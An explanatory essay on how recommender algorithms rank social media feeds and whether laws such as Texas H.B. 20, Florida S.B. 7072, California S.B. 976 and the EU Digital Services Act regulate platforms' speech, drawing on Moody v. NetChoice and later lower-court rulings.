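# Can States Regulate How Recommender Algorithms Rank Content Without Regulating Speech?

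## What does a recommender system do, and what can a law ask of it?

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user from a larger pool and ranks them, usually by a score it computes for each item. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops all use one. On the large social platforms, the score depends on data about the individual user, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different items. The result is usually called a personalized feed.

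Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and Canada have begun to impose duties on how platforms rank content. Some want to protect children, others to limit disinformation at elections or to help national film and music find an audience. Platforms reply that selecting and arranging posts is their own speech, much as a newspaper's choice of articles is, and that the state therefore may not dictate it. The strength of that argument depends on which part of the software a law regulates and what it requires the company to do.

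### How a feed comes about

What people call "the algorithm" is a suite of tightly coupled programs, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. The programs work in stages, and the first gathers a pool of candidate posts. This pool is unusually well documented for X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version and found that the software collects about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the For You timeline. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources, which rely largely on models of what the user seems to like. Learned models therefore find much of the pool, but within limits that engineers wrote by hand, such as a rule that drops any post older than 48 hours.

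Content moderation removes, labels or demotes items that break the platform's own content rules. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling on a state law about minors' feeds, places moderation near the start of the process by which Meta, TikTok and YouTube build their feeds. For example, a video that YouTube has removed for breaking its guidelines never reaches the later steps. People write these rules (Meta's fill twenty-three policies), and software does much of the enforcement. In X's 2025 code, moderation can also happen after scoring, when four more filters can remove posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code does not define "spam", so the classification is left to Grok, and the rest of the system receives only the label.

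For each post that remains, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to react in particular ways. Meta's models include p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion), the probabilities that the user will like the post, comment on it or finish the video. The models learn from records of past behaviour, so nobody at Meta decides that a given person has a 4 percent chance of commenting on a given video, but people do choose which reactions to predict. The default model in X's 2025 code predicts fifteen reactions.

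The value function then combines the predictions into one score, typically by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw the distinction that matters most for the law: predicting reactions is forecasting, while setting the weights is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Platforms adjust their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and the values X uses can differ from one experimental group of users to the next. Managers choose the aim of these adjustments, commonly longer sessions, more engagement or more return visits. Many companies also add other signals because, as *Building Human Values into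 Recommender Systems* (2022) points out, the posts that draw reactions are not always the posts that people value.

The last step is re-ordering. Engineers write rules that break up a run of posts by one author or push down posts from strangers, and the software inserts ads and suggested accounts. Meta's *Scaling the Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) lists this final reranking as a separate stage after two rounds of scoring.

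### Two posts and three weights

Suppose posts A and B have both passed moderation, and the models give these predictions for one user. The weights apply to likes, comments and completed videos, in that order.

| | p(like) | p(comment) | p(video completion) | Score with weights 1, 10, 1 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

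With a weight of 10 on comments, A scores 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80 and ranks first. With equal weights, B ranks first. Changing the weights changes which post the user sees first, even though the predictions are the same and neither formula refers to what the posts are about. If the other two weights stay at 1, A leads whenever the comment weight exceeds about 6.7. Re-ordering can reverse the result again. X's 2025 code contains a default factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow. If A comes from such an account and B does not, A's score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, below B's.

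Weights may matter less across a whole feed than they do for two posts with close scores. Cutting the value of a reply from 10 to 5 would be enough to reverse the order of A and B. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut it from 13.5 to 5. But when Li and Gao ran the new weights through a simulation of X's ranking system, built on posts about the 2024 US election, the order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995, where 1 means they are identical.

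### What a law can demand

A law can regulate almost any step in this chain, and some duties would come closer than others to dictating whether A or B goes first.

The most direct duties concern particular content. A law might require a platform to carry a post that its moderation rules would remove, promote a post because it is local news, or demote one because of its subject. The Texas and Florida statutes that reached the US Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) were of this kind, since they restricted how platforms moderate. Canadian policy on discoverability aims to promote certain works, such as Canadian programs, so that people can find them more easily on a service.

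A law can instead restrict the personal data a feed uses. California's Senate Bill 976, the law at issue in the 2026 order, bars companies from giving minors feeds that rely on information associated with the user, unless a parent consents or the company does not know that the user is a minor. A platform could keep the weights in the table but not the predictions, because the predictions describe one person. It would presumably have to rank A and B by how people in general react or by time of posting, or show posts from creators the minor has asked to see.

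The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows personalized feeds but requires very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give users an alternative. Under Article 38, these platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender system that does not use profiling, EU law's term for the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

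Disclosure duties do not change the feed. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. In the example, a platform could truthfully write that it ranks posts by predicted likes, comments and completed videos, but a reader still could not tell whether A or B comes first, because that depends on the weights. Bekavac and Mayer had the same problem when they audited X's code. The 2025 release names 30 ranking weights but sets them all to zero and leaves out the values X actually uses, which is one of thirteen points where the audit could go no further. Article 40 requires more than Article 27, since it gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to study systemic risks, but the DSA does not say whether that includes source code.

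A systemic risk, in the DSA, is a large-scale harm that very large platforms must assess and reduce, and Articles 34 and 35 name the design of recommender systems as one of its possible causes. The law does not prescribe weights, so the company has to work out what a comment weight of 10 does, such as whether it rewards quarrels, and find its own remedy. Finding one can be hard. Li and Gao simulated 2,083 sets of weights to see which would reduce the advantage of posts that link to low-credibility sources. Only 1 percent achieved at least half the reduction they got by adding a threshold to the formula, which marks a post down unless it is predicted to get enough replies and quotes. At a strict setting, the threshold cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by about 8 percent, but it did not push down posts whose individual claims were misleading any more than other posts.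 These results come from a simulation, not a live feed, but they suggest that a regulator who asks only for different weights may achieve very little.

Some laws leave the ranking unchanged but require platforms to remove features around it, such as autoplay, endless scrolling or notifications at night. Users would see posts in the same order but might stop sooner. A legislature can also set no rules in advance and instead make a platform liable if its feed injures someone. The law then doesn't specify how much weight the ranking should give to comments, for example, so the company must guess which weight will keep it out of court. In the United States, Section 230 of the federal Communications Act limits this approach by shielding platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

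Statutes often combine these duties. Besides its limit on personal data, the California law lets parents choose a non-personalized feed as their child's default and sets a default limit of one hour a day on the personalized feed. A court may have to judge each part separately.

### The two questions in court

When a platform challenges such a law, the court asks whether the regulated activity is expression and, if so, whether the state has justified limiting it.

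In the United States, the claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects speech and inherently expressive conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that conduct must be communicative enough in its own right to qualify, and that intending to express an idea is not sufficient. The judge in the California case found that the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds were expressive, so he never asked the state to justify its law.

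If the activity is expression, the level of scrutiny depends on whether the law applies based on the subject or message of the speech. A law that does is content-based and normally faces strict scrutiny, so the state must prove that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts presume that such laws are unconstitutional, and few survive. A content-neutral law may face only intermediate scrutiny. The state's interest must then be important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, though it need not be the least restrictive means available. A duty to promote B because it is news would be content-based. A cap on the comment weight for every post looks neutral on its face. An exemption can make a law content-based. A federal trial court in Virginia applied strict scrutiny to a limit on minors' time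 on social media because the statute exempted sites devoted to news, sports and some other subjects.

A law compels speech when it forces a person or company to make or carry expression. Such laws generally count as content-based, but courts have upheld duties to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about a company's terms of service under a test that is easier for the state to meet.

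A company can challenge a law in all its uses, which is called a facial challenge, or only as applied to a particular party. In free-speech cases a facial challenge succeeds if a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional when weighed against its legitimate ones. The court must therefore consider every service the law covers, and one company can run several kinds. In *Moody* the Supreme Court thought that Facebook's curated News Feed might be expressive while its delivery of private messages might not be. Many rulings also come early, on a request for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement until the case is decided. The company then has to show only that it is likely to win, so the outcome can change once the facts are in.

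Canadian courts ask the same two questions under different rules. Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of expression, and section 1 allows limits that the government can show are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test for justifying a limit in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The government must have a pressing and substantial objective, and its measure must be rationally connected to that objective, impair the right as little as reasonably possible, and have benefits that outweigh the harm to the right.

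Article 10(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights permits a restriction on expression if it is provided for by law, pursues one of a list of aims such as protecting health or the rights of others, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to its aim. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which governs EU legislation such as the DSA, also requires a basis in law, along with respect for the essence of the right, a genuine objective of general interest or the protection of other people's rights, and proportionality. Proportionality is the common core of the Canadian and European tests. A limit is proportionate if it has a good aim and goes no further than that aim justifies. A judge applying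 this test to a ban on using personal data would consider whether an optional second feed would have protected users just as well. Under American intermediate scrutiny, the existence of such a milder option would not by itself defeat the law.

All these rights generally bind states, not private companies. A user whose post X ranks at the bottom of every feed has no claim against X under the First Amendment or the Canadian Charter. X can invoke its own freedom of expression against a state that tells it how to rank posts, and users can invoke theirs against a law that cuts them off from posts they want to read. A legislature may still require companies to take rights into account. Article 34 of the DSA, for example, requires very large platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Platforms owe that duty under the statute, however, and can challenge the statute in court.

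## When is arranging other people's speech itself speech in American law?

Platforms usually do not write the posts they rank, so to invoke the First Amendment against a law on ranking, a platform has to show that selecting and arranging other people's words is expression of its own. Both sides rely on six Supreme Court decisions from 1974 to 2006, none of them about the internet. In four, a newspaper, a utility, cable operators and the organizers of a parade persuaded the justices that the government was interfering with their own speech. In the other two, the owner of a shopping mall and a group of law schools failed to do so. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), on state laws about social media moderation, builds on all six.

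### Hosts that speak and hosts that do not

Florida once required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's record to print the candidate's reply. The *Miami Herald* refused to print one from Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court held that the law violated the First Amendment. The justices reasoned that editors decide what goes into a paper, and that Florida had put regulation in the editors' place. They had some sympathy for the complaint that a few media companies had gained the power to manipulate public opinion, but they did not think it entitled the government to correct the problem.

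The same reasoning protected a company outside the press. Pacific Gas & Electric, a private utility in California, enclosed a newsletter with its bills, and the state ordered the company to include material from a consumer group with other views on energy policy. In *PG&E* (1986) the Court ruled for the utility, though no single opinion had a majority. The state's wish to offer the public a wider variety of views did not justify making the company carry speech it disagreed with.

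*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) concerned a federal rule that cable operators must set aside some channels for local broadcast stations. The Court had no doubt that operators engage in expression when they choose which stations and programs to carry. But the operators lost in a second ruling in 1997, because the Court found the rule necessary to preserve local broadcasting for households without cable. Both sides can therefore cite *Turner*, which confirms that arranging other people's programs is speech but also shows that the government may regulate the arrangement for the right reason.

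In *Hurley* (1995), the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade objected to a Massachusetts requirement that they admit a gay and lesbian group. They had let in almost everyone else, and the parade had no single theme. The Court held unanimously that every contingent affects what a parade communicates, so the organizers could exclude a message they disliked without showing that the rest of the parade made one coherent point.

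The mall owner in *PruneYard* (1980) had a weaker case. California law required him to let people hand out leaflets on his property, but he did not claim that the mall was expressing anything or that he objected to the leaflets' content. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools did object to the military's policy on gay service members and wanted to keep its recruiters off campus, but a federal statute required them to let the recruiters in. The Court said that a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews. In both cases, the Court also said that people were unlikely to mistake the visitors' views for the host's, a point that became important later.

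In *Moody*, the Supreme Court concluded from these decisions that an order to host other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if the host is engaged in its own expression and the order would change that expression. Courts must apply this test to each of the host's functions separately. A law school that lends a room to a recruiter is not speaking, but the *Moody* majority observed that the Court could not have decided *FAIR* the same way if the statute had regulated what happens in class.

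### Two rulings on search engines

Well before *Moody*, two federal trial courts had to decide whether search results are speech. Private parties unhappy with how they were ranked brought both cases, and neither involved a state defending a law.

Search King placed clients' advertisements on websites at prices that depended partly on each site's PageRank, Google's numerical rating of a page's importance. When Search King's own rating dropped in 2002, it sued Google for interfering with its contracts. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), the court assumed that Google had lowered the rating on purpose but still dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that although the calculation behind PageRank may be objective, its result is an opinion about how significant a site is. Other search engines weigh factors differently and reach different results, none of which can be proved false. The First Amendment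 protects such opinions, so Google's rating could not be the wrongful act that the claim required.

*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014) relied on editorial discretion instead. New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China sued Baidu, the Chinese search company, under civil-rights laws, accusing it of keeping their work out of the results it showed in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, drawing on *Tornillo* and *Hurley*. He reasoned that a search engine must make editorial judgments about what to include and what to put first. It made no difference to him that software produces the results, since people wrote the software and built into it their own judgments about what users would find relevant. He also distinguished Baidu from the cable operators in *Turner*, because a dissatisfied user can move to another search engine with a click.

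Neither decision binds other courts, and PageRank is an awkward analogy for a personalized feed. A site's PageRank was the same for every searcher, so it is natural to call it Google's opinion of the site, whereas the probability that a user will comment on a post is a forecast about that user. Furman's reasoning helps platforms more, because engineers who build a feed to give people what they want are making much the kind of judgment he described. But the justices cited neither case in *Moody*, where Justice Amy Coney Barrett listed Google Search among the functions that a court would have to analyse separately.

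### The Florida and Texas laws

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws against what their legislators saw as the suppression of conservative views on large platforms. Florida's S.B. 7072 applies to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. It bars them from giving lower priority to posts by or about political candidates, and from acting against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. Platforms must apply their moderation standards consistently and may change their rules no more than once every 30 days. They must also let users opt out of the ranking software and see posts in sequential or chronological order. Users can sue for up to $100,000 per violation.

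Texas's H.B. 20 covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. Its central rule is that a platform may not "censor" people or posts because of their viewpoint. The statute defines censoring to include removal, "de-boosting" and any denial of equal visibility. The state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not just the posts in favour of it. Like Florida's law, H.B. 20 also requires platforms to explain individual moderation decisions to users.

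Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both statutes on their face, and trial courts blocked both before they took effect. The appeals courts disagreed. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, upheld almost all of the Florida injunction, reasoning that a platform that removes or demotes a post acts on its own view of what is worth spreading. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group, reported that the court found the mall and law-school cases did not apply because expression is a platform's core function. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reversed the injunction against H.B. 20. It held that moderating content is "not speech" and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

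### What the majority said about feeds

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *Moody* treats Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage much like a newspaper's opinion page. Users write the messages, but the feed as a whole is the platform's product, which it shapes by deciding which messages to remove, label or demote. Facebook's Community Standards and YouTube's Community Guidelines list what the companies disfavour, and their engineers write algorithms to carry out those policies, for example by promoting sources the company considers trustworthy. H.B. 20 would have stopped the companies from disfavouring posts because they support Nazi ideology, for example, or discourage vaccination. In the majority's view, that would change what the feeds convey, just as Florida's right-of-reply law would have changed the *Miami Herald*.

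The Fifth Circuit had objected that platforms publish nearly everything they receive. Kagan replied that *Hurley* had protected parade organizers who excluded almost nobody. She also noted that Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021, and that YouTube deleted more than 6 million videos in a single quarter. The Fifth Circuit had also argued that nobody attributes a stranger's post to Facebook. The majority thought users might well attribute the overall mix of posts to the platform, and pointed out that *Turner* had protected cable operators even though viewers were unlikely to confuse an operator with a station.

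This reasoning covers ranking as well as removal. The majority concluded that platforms make expressive choices when they use their standards to decide what a feed will show or in what order. Requiring a platform to move a demoted post back up the feed would therefore interfere with expression, just as requiring it to restore a deleted post would.

Texas then had to justify its law. The majority did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because H.B. 20 failed even intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Texas had openly said that it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. Its lawyers called this preventing viewpoint discrimination. Kagan answered that in First Amendment law the phrase refers to what governments may not do to private speakers, while Texas was using it to stop private speakers from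 choosing their own views. A state may try to expose the public to a wide range of opinion by other means, such as competition law, but it may not force a private speaker to carry more of some views and less of others.

The majority rejected only Texas's interest in changing the mix of speech on platforms. *Turner* did not help Texas because Congress had acted in that case to keep broadcasters in business, not to change what anyone said. The majority added that many other interests relating to social media could meet the test. A state that regulated feeds to protect children's sleep, for instance, would be relying on a different interest from Texas's.

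### What the Court decided and what it advised

NetChoice still did not win a ruling that either law was invalid. All nine justices voted to set aside both appeals judgments, including the Eleventh Circuit's, although the majority largely agreed with that court on the First Amendment. The associations had challenged every application of the laws, but the lower courts had considered almost nothing beyond main feeds. Nobody had established whether the laws also cover direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on the shopping site Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo, or whether the states could lawfully regulate those. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to determine everything each law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. Kagan wrote that main feeds might be what the laws principally regulated, and should count accordingly,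 but that the parties might have focused on them for tactical reasons.

None of that depended on whether a feed is speech. Justice Samuel Alito, in an opinion that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined, therefore called everything beyond the failure of the facial challenge "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that later courts need not follow. Thomas added that the majority had repeated the lower courts' mistake by singling out two feeds from everything the platforms do. The majority said it addressed the question because the Fifth Circuit had to redo its analysis and, without correction, would again start from the view that moderation is not speech.

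Six justices joined the review of the older cases, but only five joined in applying them to Facebook's and YouTube's feeds and rejecting Texas's asserted interest. The sixth, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the records were too thin to preview the merits. She wrote that a court must look at how a regulated activity actually functions, and that a rough resemblance between content moderation and an older example is not enough.

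Commentators took the passages on feeds seriously, whatever their legal status. Goldman (2024), writing for the Cato Institute, found the remand anticlimactic but called Kagan's opinion "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online". Kosseff (2024) thought the opinion was probably not the final word on the two laws, but considered it an important statement that online speech gets no separate set of rules. By August 2026, the Congressional Research Service was describing the conclusion in the passages on feeds as something the Court had "held".

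Alito has the better formal argument that the majority's discussion of feeds is not binding. The majority explained that it was vacating the judgments for reasons separate from the First Amendment merits, and the outcome would have been the same without that discussion. But a lower court that disregarded it would be ignoring what five justices said about Texas's law as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and would risk reversal. In practice, the guidance is limited more by its subject, because the majority addressed the record as it then stood and moderation policies applied to main feeds.

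### Footnote 5

The majority's argument for protecting feeds relies on the platforms' written standards. In its fifth footnote, the majority did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without regard to independent content standards. It distinguished Facebook's and YouTube's feeds because the companies' guidelines contain many judgments about which speech deserves promotion, regardless of who is viewing it, and the feeds reflect those judgments.

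The footnote leaves unclear how much ranking is unprotected. Moderation rules clearly count as independent standards, and a prediction that a particular user will like a post clearly does not. The weights in a value function are harder to classify. A manager who makes a comment count as much as ten likes has made a judgment that applies to every user, but it concerns reactions, not what posts are about. The majority did not explain whether such a choice is an independent standard.

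It also did not explain whether a court should classify a feed as a whole or stage by stage. Every large social network has some content rules. If one such rule is enough to make the entire feed expressive, the footnote describes almost no real service. If a court may separate the moderation of posts from the scoring of those that remain, the footnote could describe much of what people call "the algorithm". Judges have since faced this question in cases about minors' feeds, including the case over California's Senate Bill 976.

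Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, wrote separately about the same gap. In her first example, people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that decision even if no person sees the individual deletions, because the algorithm carries out a human choice. In her next example, an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She wrote that the constitutional implications "might be different" for that kind of algorithm.

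Barrett then asked whether any person with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude a point of view when a platform's owners tell a large language model to remove "hateful" content and let the model work out what is hateful. She left the question open, but suggested that technology can weaken the link between what happens to a post and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Her example was hypothetical in 2024, but X's reliance on Grok to decide what counts as spam comes close to it. The company could reply that it chose the category, the model and what happens to a labelled post, but Barrett's opinion doesn't settle whether those choices are enough.

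Justice Barrett also had doubts about foreign-owned platforms. Foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so it might matter if executives in another country decide which views a platform spreads and American staff merely write the code. She advised platforms worried about their main feeds to challenge such laws as applied to those feeds, so that a court could examine one function at a time.

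### Alito and Thomas

Barrett doubted whether some feeds qualify under the majority's test, and Alito proposed a more demanding one. Under his test, a host must show that it exercises editorial discretion over what it carries, that it uses the compilation to express "some sort of collective point", at least at a fairly abstract level, and that the speech it is required to carry would affect its message. *The Oxford Book of English Poetry* qualifies because the choice of poems expresses the editors' view of which ones deserve attention. In his view, a neighbourhood directory that lists everyone who asks to be in it does not qualify, and neither does a compilation in chronological order.

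Kagan, writing for the majority, and Alito disagree largely about how to read *Hurley*, *PruneYard* and *FAIR*. Both accept the line in *Hurley* that protection does not require a narrow, easily stated message. Kagan took this to mean that a platform may admit nearly everything and still have a right to exclude a few posts. Alito stressed a different passage, which says that a procession of unrelated segments might express nothing. Kagan thought the mall in *PruneYard* and the law schools in *FAIR* lost because they were not engaged in expression, while Alito thought the decisive reason was that nobody would attribute the visitors' views to them. If Alito is right about why they lost, the states have a much stronger argument, because hardly anyone thinks Facebook agrees with each post it displays.

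Alito also doubted the comparison with newspapers. Editors in 1974 assigned the articles and marked up the typescript in blue pencil. Platforms do not select the texts their users submit, and they leave most moderation to algorithms that their own programmers may not fully understand. Facebook and YouTube each handle more than four petabytes of data a day, and Alito asked whether a little unwelcome speech would alter any overall message amid that much material. Reddit says that its users, not central algorithms, moderate its forums, and he thought a company that outsources curation entirely could hardly call the result its own expression. He objected that the majority had accepted the newspaper analogy before NetChoice had shown how the platforms work, but he did not conclude that the Texas law was valid for main feeds.

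These questions are as much about evidence as about law, and the code and court records that have since become public support both sides. The hand-written rules and weights support the platforms' claim to editorial discretion, but a scoring stage that depends little on a post's subject makes it harder to identify a collective point in the order of the feed.

Thomas joined Alito's opinion and also wrote his own, which no other justice joined. He wanted the lower courts to consider whether some platforms are common carriers. The law has long required common carriers, historically transport and communications businesses, to serve everyone. Alito also criticized the majority for not addressing the argument that Facebook and YouTube have become common carriers. Thomas further argued that federal courts have no power to hear facial challenges, because the Constitution limits courts to disputes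 between actual parties, and a ruling that a law is void in all its uses decides the cases of people who are not before the court.

### Back in the lower courts

In the Texas case, the associations had argued that the Fifth Circuit should leave the injunction in place until a final judgment, while the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, wanted it lifted. Communications Daily (2024) reported that he told the court footnote 5 left open whether a platform speaks when its algorithms only follow users' behaviour. He also wanted the industry to say, for each application of the law, whether it was claiming First Amendment protection or immunity under Section 230, which rests on the idea that posts are someone else's speech.

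In November 2024 a Fifth Circuit panel, in an opinion by Judge Oldham (2024), sent *NetChoice, L.L.C. v. Paxton* back to the trial court to gather facts. For each covered service, the trial court must determine what the law regulates, how the company moderates content and how its algorithms work. Oldham said that X's For You and Following feeds, for example, might need separate answers. He expected the trial court to reject any attempt to win by focusing on the main feeds. That is stricter than Kagan's majority opinion, which left open that those feeds might be the main things the law regulates. Oldham cited footnote 5 of her opinion as a reason for discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but did not repeat the majority's view that Facebook's and YouTube's feeds are protected expression. Calvert (2024), in *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough*, thought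 this could mean a longer and harder fight for companies that had just won.

NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) keeps the facial challenge but adds, as a fallback, the kind of as-applied claim that Barrett had recommended. It names eight services, including Facebook, Reddit, X and YouTube. It alleges that people created all of the services' moderation policies and that their "content-moderation" algorithms do not respond solely to how users act. These allegations address the question in footnote 5 for the software that enforces the rules. They do not directly address the models and weights that rank the remaining posts, so Texas can still raise that question about ranking.

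The first issue in the Florida case was the meaning of "social media platforms". The statute defines the term broadly, and the definition might cover all kinds of internet services. A broad reading can help the state here, because every additional service that Florida may lawfully regulate counts against the claim that the law is invalid as a whole. Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida considered the question in *Order Denying the Motions to Dismiss and to Compel Discovery* (2025), which allowed the suit to continue.

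Both sides then asked Judge Hinkle to decide the case without a trial. In June 2026, five years after the suit began, he refused both requests, leaving the statute's validity to be decided at trial. He nonetheless criticized the law in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). Hinkle wrote that the law compels platforms to host speech that violates their standards, and that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks show "rather clearly" that the law is based on viewpoint. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) blames the Supreme Court's ruling for the need to hold a trial anyway. NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* presents the order as the end of Florida's argument that the First Amendment does not apply to websites' editorial decisions.

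## Can a state bar feeds built from users' data?

In footnote 5 of *Moody*, the majority did not address feeds that only give users what their behaviour suggests they want. Later the same year, California passed a law on feeds of that kind, Senate Bill 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. It restricts the information that a platform's software may use to choose posts for minors, but does not dictate which posts they may see or which must come first. Federal judges have since ruled on that restriction three times without settling whether it limits anyone's speech.

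### What California restricts

The legislature found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform. It also cited a US Surgeon General report that linked young people's social media use with poor sleep, depression and self-harm. The statute's main remedy is to limit what it calls an "addictive feed".

The definition of an addictive feed covers any part of a website or app that recommends, selects or prioritizes several pieces of user-generated or user-shared media for a user, based "in whole or in part" on information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device. A feed can meet this definition even if nobody is addicted to it. A single personal signal is enough, even if the rest of the formula is the same for everybody. A streaming service that offers only films it has licensed appears to fall outside the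 definition, because its users did not generate or share the films.

The exceptions protect minors' deliberate choices. A platform may show minors the media or creators they have expressly requested, and it may answer searches as long as it does not tie the search terms to the user. It may use privacy settings, technical information about the device and signals that the user is a minor. It may also offer the next item in a creator's existing series if the item does not play automatically. A teenager who follows a cooking channel can have a feed of that channel's videos, but if the app adds a stranger's cooking video because she finished the last three, the law covers the feed. Private messages are exempt. Services where users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews are exempt altogether, as are services that run a feed mainly for cloud storage.

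Until January 1, 2027, a company needs a parent's verifiable consent only for users it actually knows to be minors. From then on, it must apply the restrictions to everyone it has not reasonably determined to be an adult, under rules the state's attorney general has to write.

Even with a parent's consent, a minor can use the personalized feed for only one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit. The parent can instead choose a default feed, which may use no information about the child except age or status as a minor. A child who reaches the one-hour limit can presumably still use the rest of the app.

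### Why a trade group could not win

NetChoice challenged the law on behalf of its members and on its face. At the end of 2024 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in San Jose, refused to block the feed rules, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, agreed with him. Nelson (2025), writing for the three judges in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, ruled only on what NetChoice had failed to prove and left open whether its members' feeds are speech.

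A trade group may sue for its members only if, among other conditions, the court can decide the claim without proof from each member. NetChoice has more than a hundred members. It named six platforms that it suggested the law covers and supplied declarations about how three of them work (YouTube, Facebook and Instagram). The court needed more because, in its view, whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm depends on that algorithm's design.

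Nelson described a spectrum. An algorithm that promotes the platform's own message is likely to be protected speech, since it resembles a human editor's work. An algorithm that responds only to how users act "probably is not expressive", because it reflects users' revealed preferences back to them. Between these extremes, an algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editorial directions. Nelson did not place any company on this spectrum, and a court could not do so without evidence from the company itself.

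The facial challenge failed because NetChoice, as in *Moody*, had not established everything the law covers or how the covered services' algorithms work. Nelson could not tell whether the law reaches Airbnb, chess.com, or the websites of ESPN and the *Wall Street Journal*. He conceded that current doctrine may make it unrealistic to prove this much. He also ruled that a court must assume that any application NetChoice does not challenge is constitutional, so every service missing from the record counted in California's favour.

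NetChoice persuaded the panel to block a default setting that hid the number of likes on a post. On the definition of an addictive feed, however, the panel rejected NetChoice's argument that the exemption for commercial transactions and consumer reviews makes the whole law content-based. That ruling could matter a great deal to California if a court ever decides that feeds are speech. The panel called the question close, and compared the exemption to laws that single out solicitation, which the Supreme Court treats as content-neutral even though an official has to look at the words to apply them. The federal court in Virginia applied strict scrutiny to a time limit for minors, but the exemptions in that case were for news and sports, which are easier to describe as subjects.

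Two months later, Meta and Google sued, as did TikTok, which does not belong to NetChoice. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) states in its first paragraph that the company was suing because the Ninth Circuit had made its participation necessary.

### The mirror and the blank

On August 5, 2026, Judge Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the three cases, in the first decision to apply footnote 5 to particular companies' feeds under this law. He asked the companies what they express through their feeds. TikTok answered that by placing a video in a user's feed, it tells the user that the video fits its values and that it expects the user to find the video informative or entertaining. YouTube and Meta gave similar answers. Davila reduced all three to roughly "we think you will find this content interesting" and concluded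 that the companies had not shown this to be a message of their own.

Davila reasoned that the companies use models to estimate what interests a user from viewing history and other data, rather than deciding it themselves, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He drew on a brief by several scholars and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC (2026) summarizes its position by saying that behavioural profiling is not expressive. In the passage Davila quoted, EPIC and the scholars say the companies' choices are designed to evaluate users and therefore take no account of what the selected media mean.

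California's lawyers restated this argument at the hearing, and Davila adopted their version. In it, a company tells its users that it is showing them *blank* because it thinks *blank* will interest them. The state argued that editorial judgment consists in choosing what fills the blank, and that the company leaves this choice to a formula. People at Meta made the choice themselves when they banned nudity, but a feed can fill up with cat videos without anyone in the boardroom holding a view on cats.

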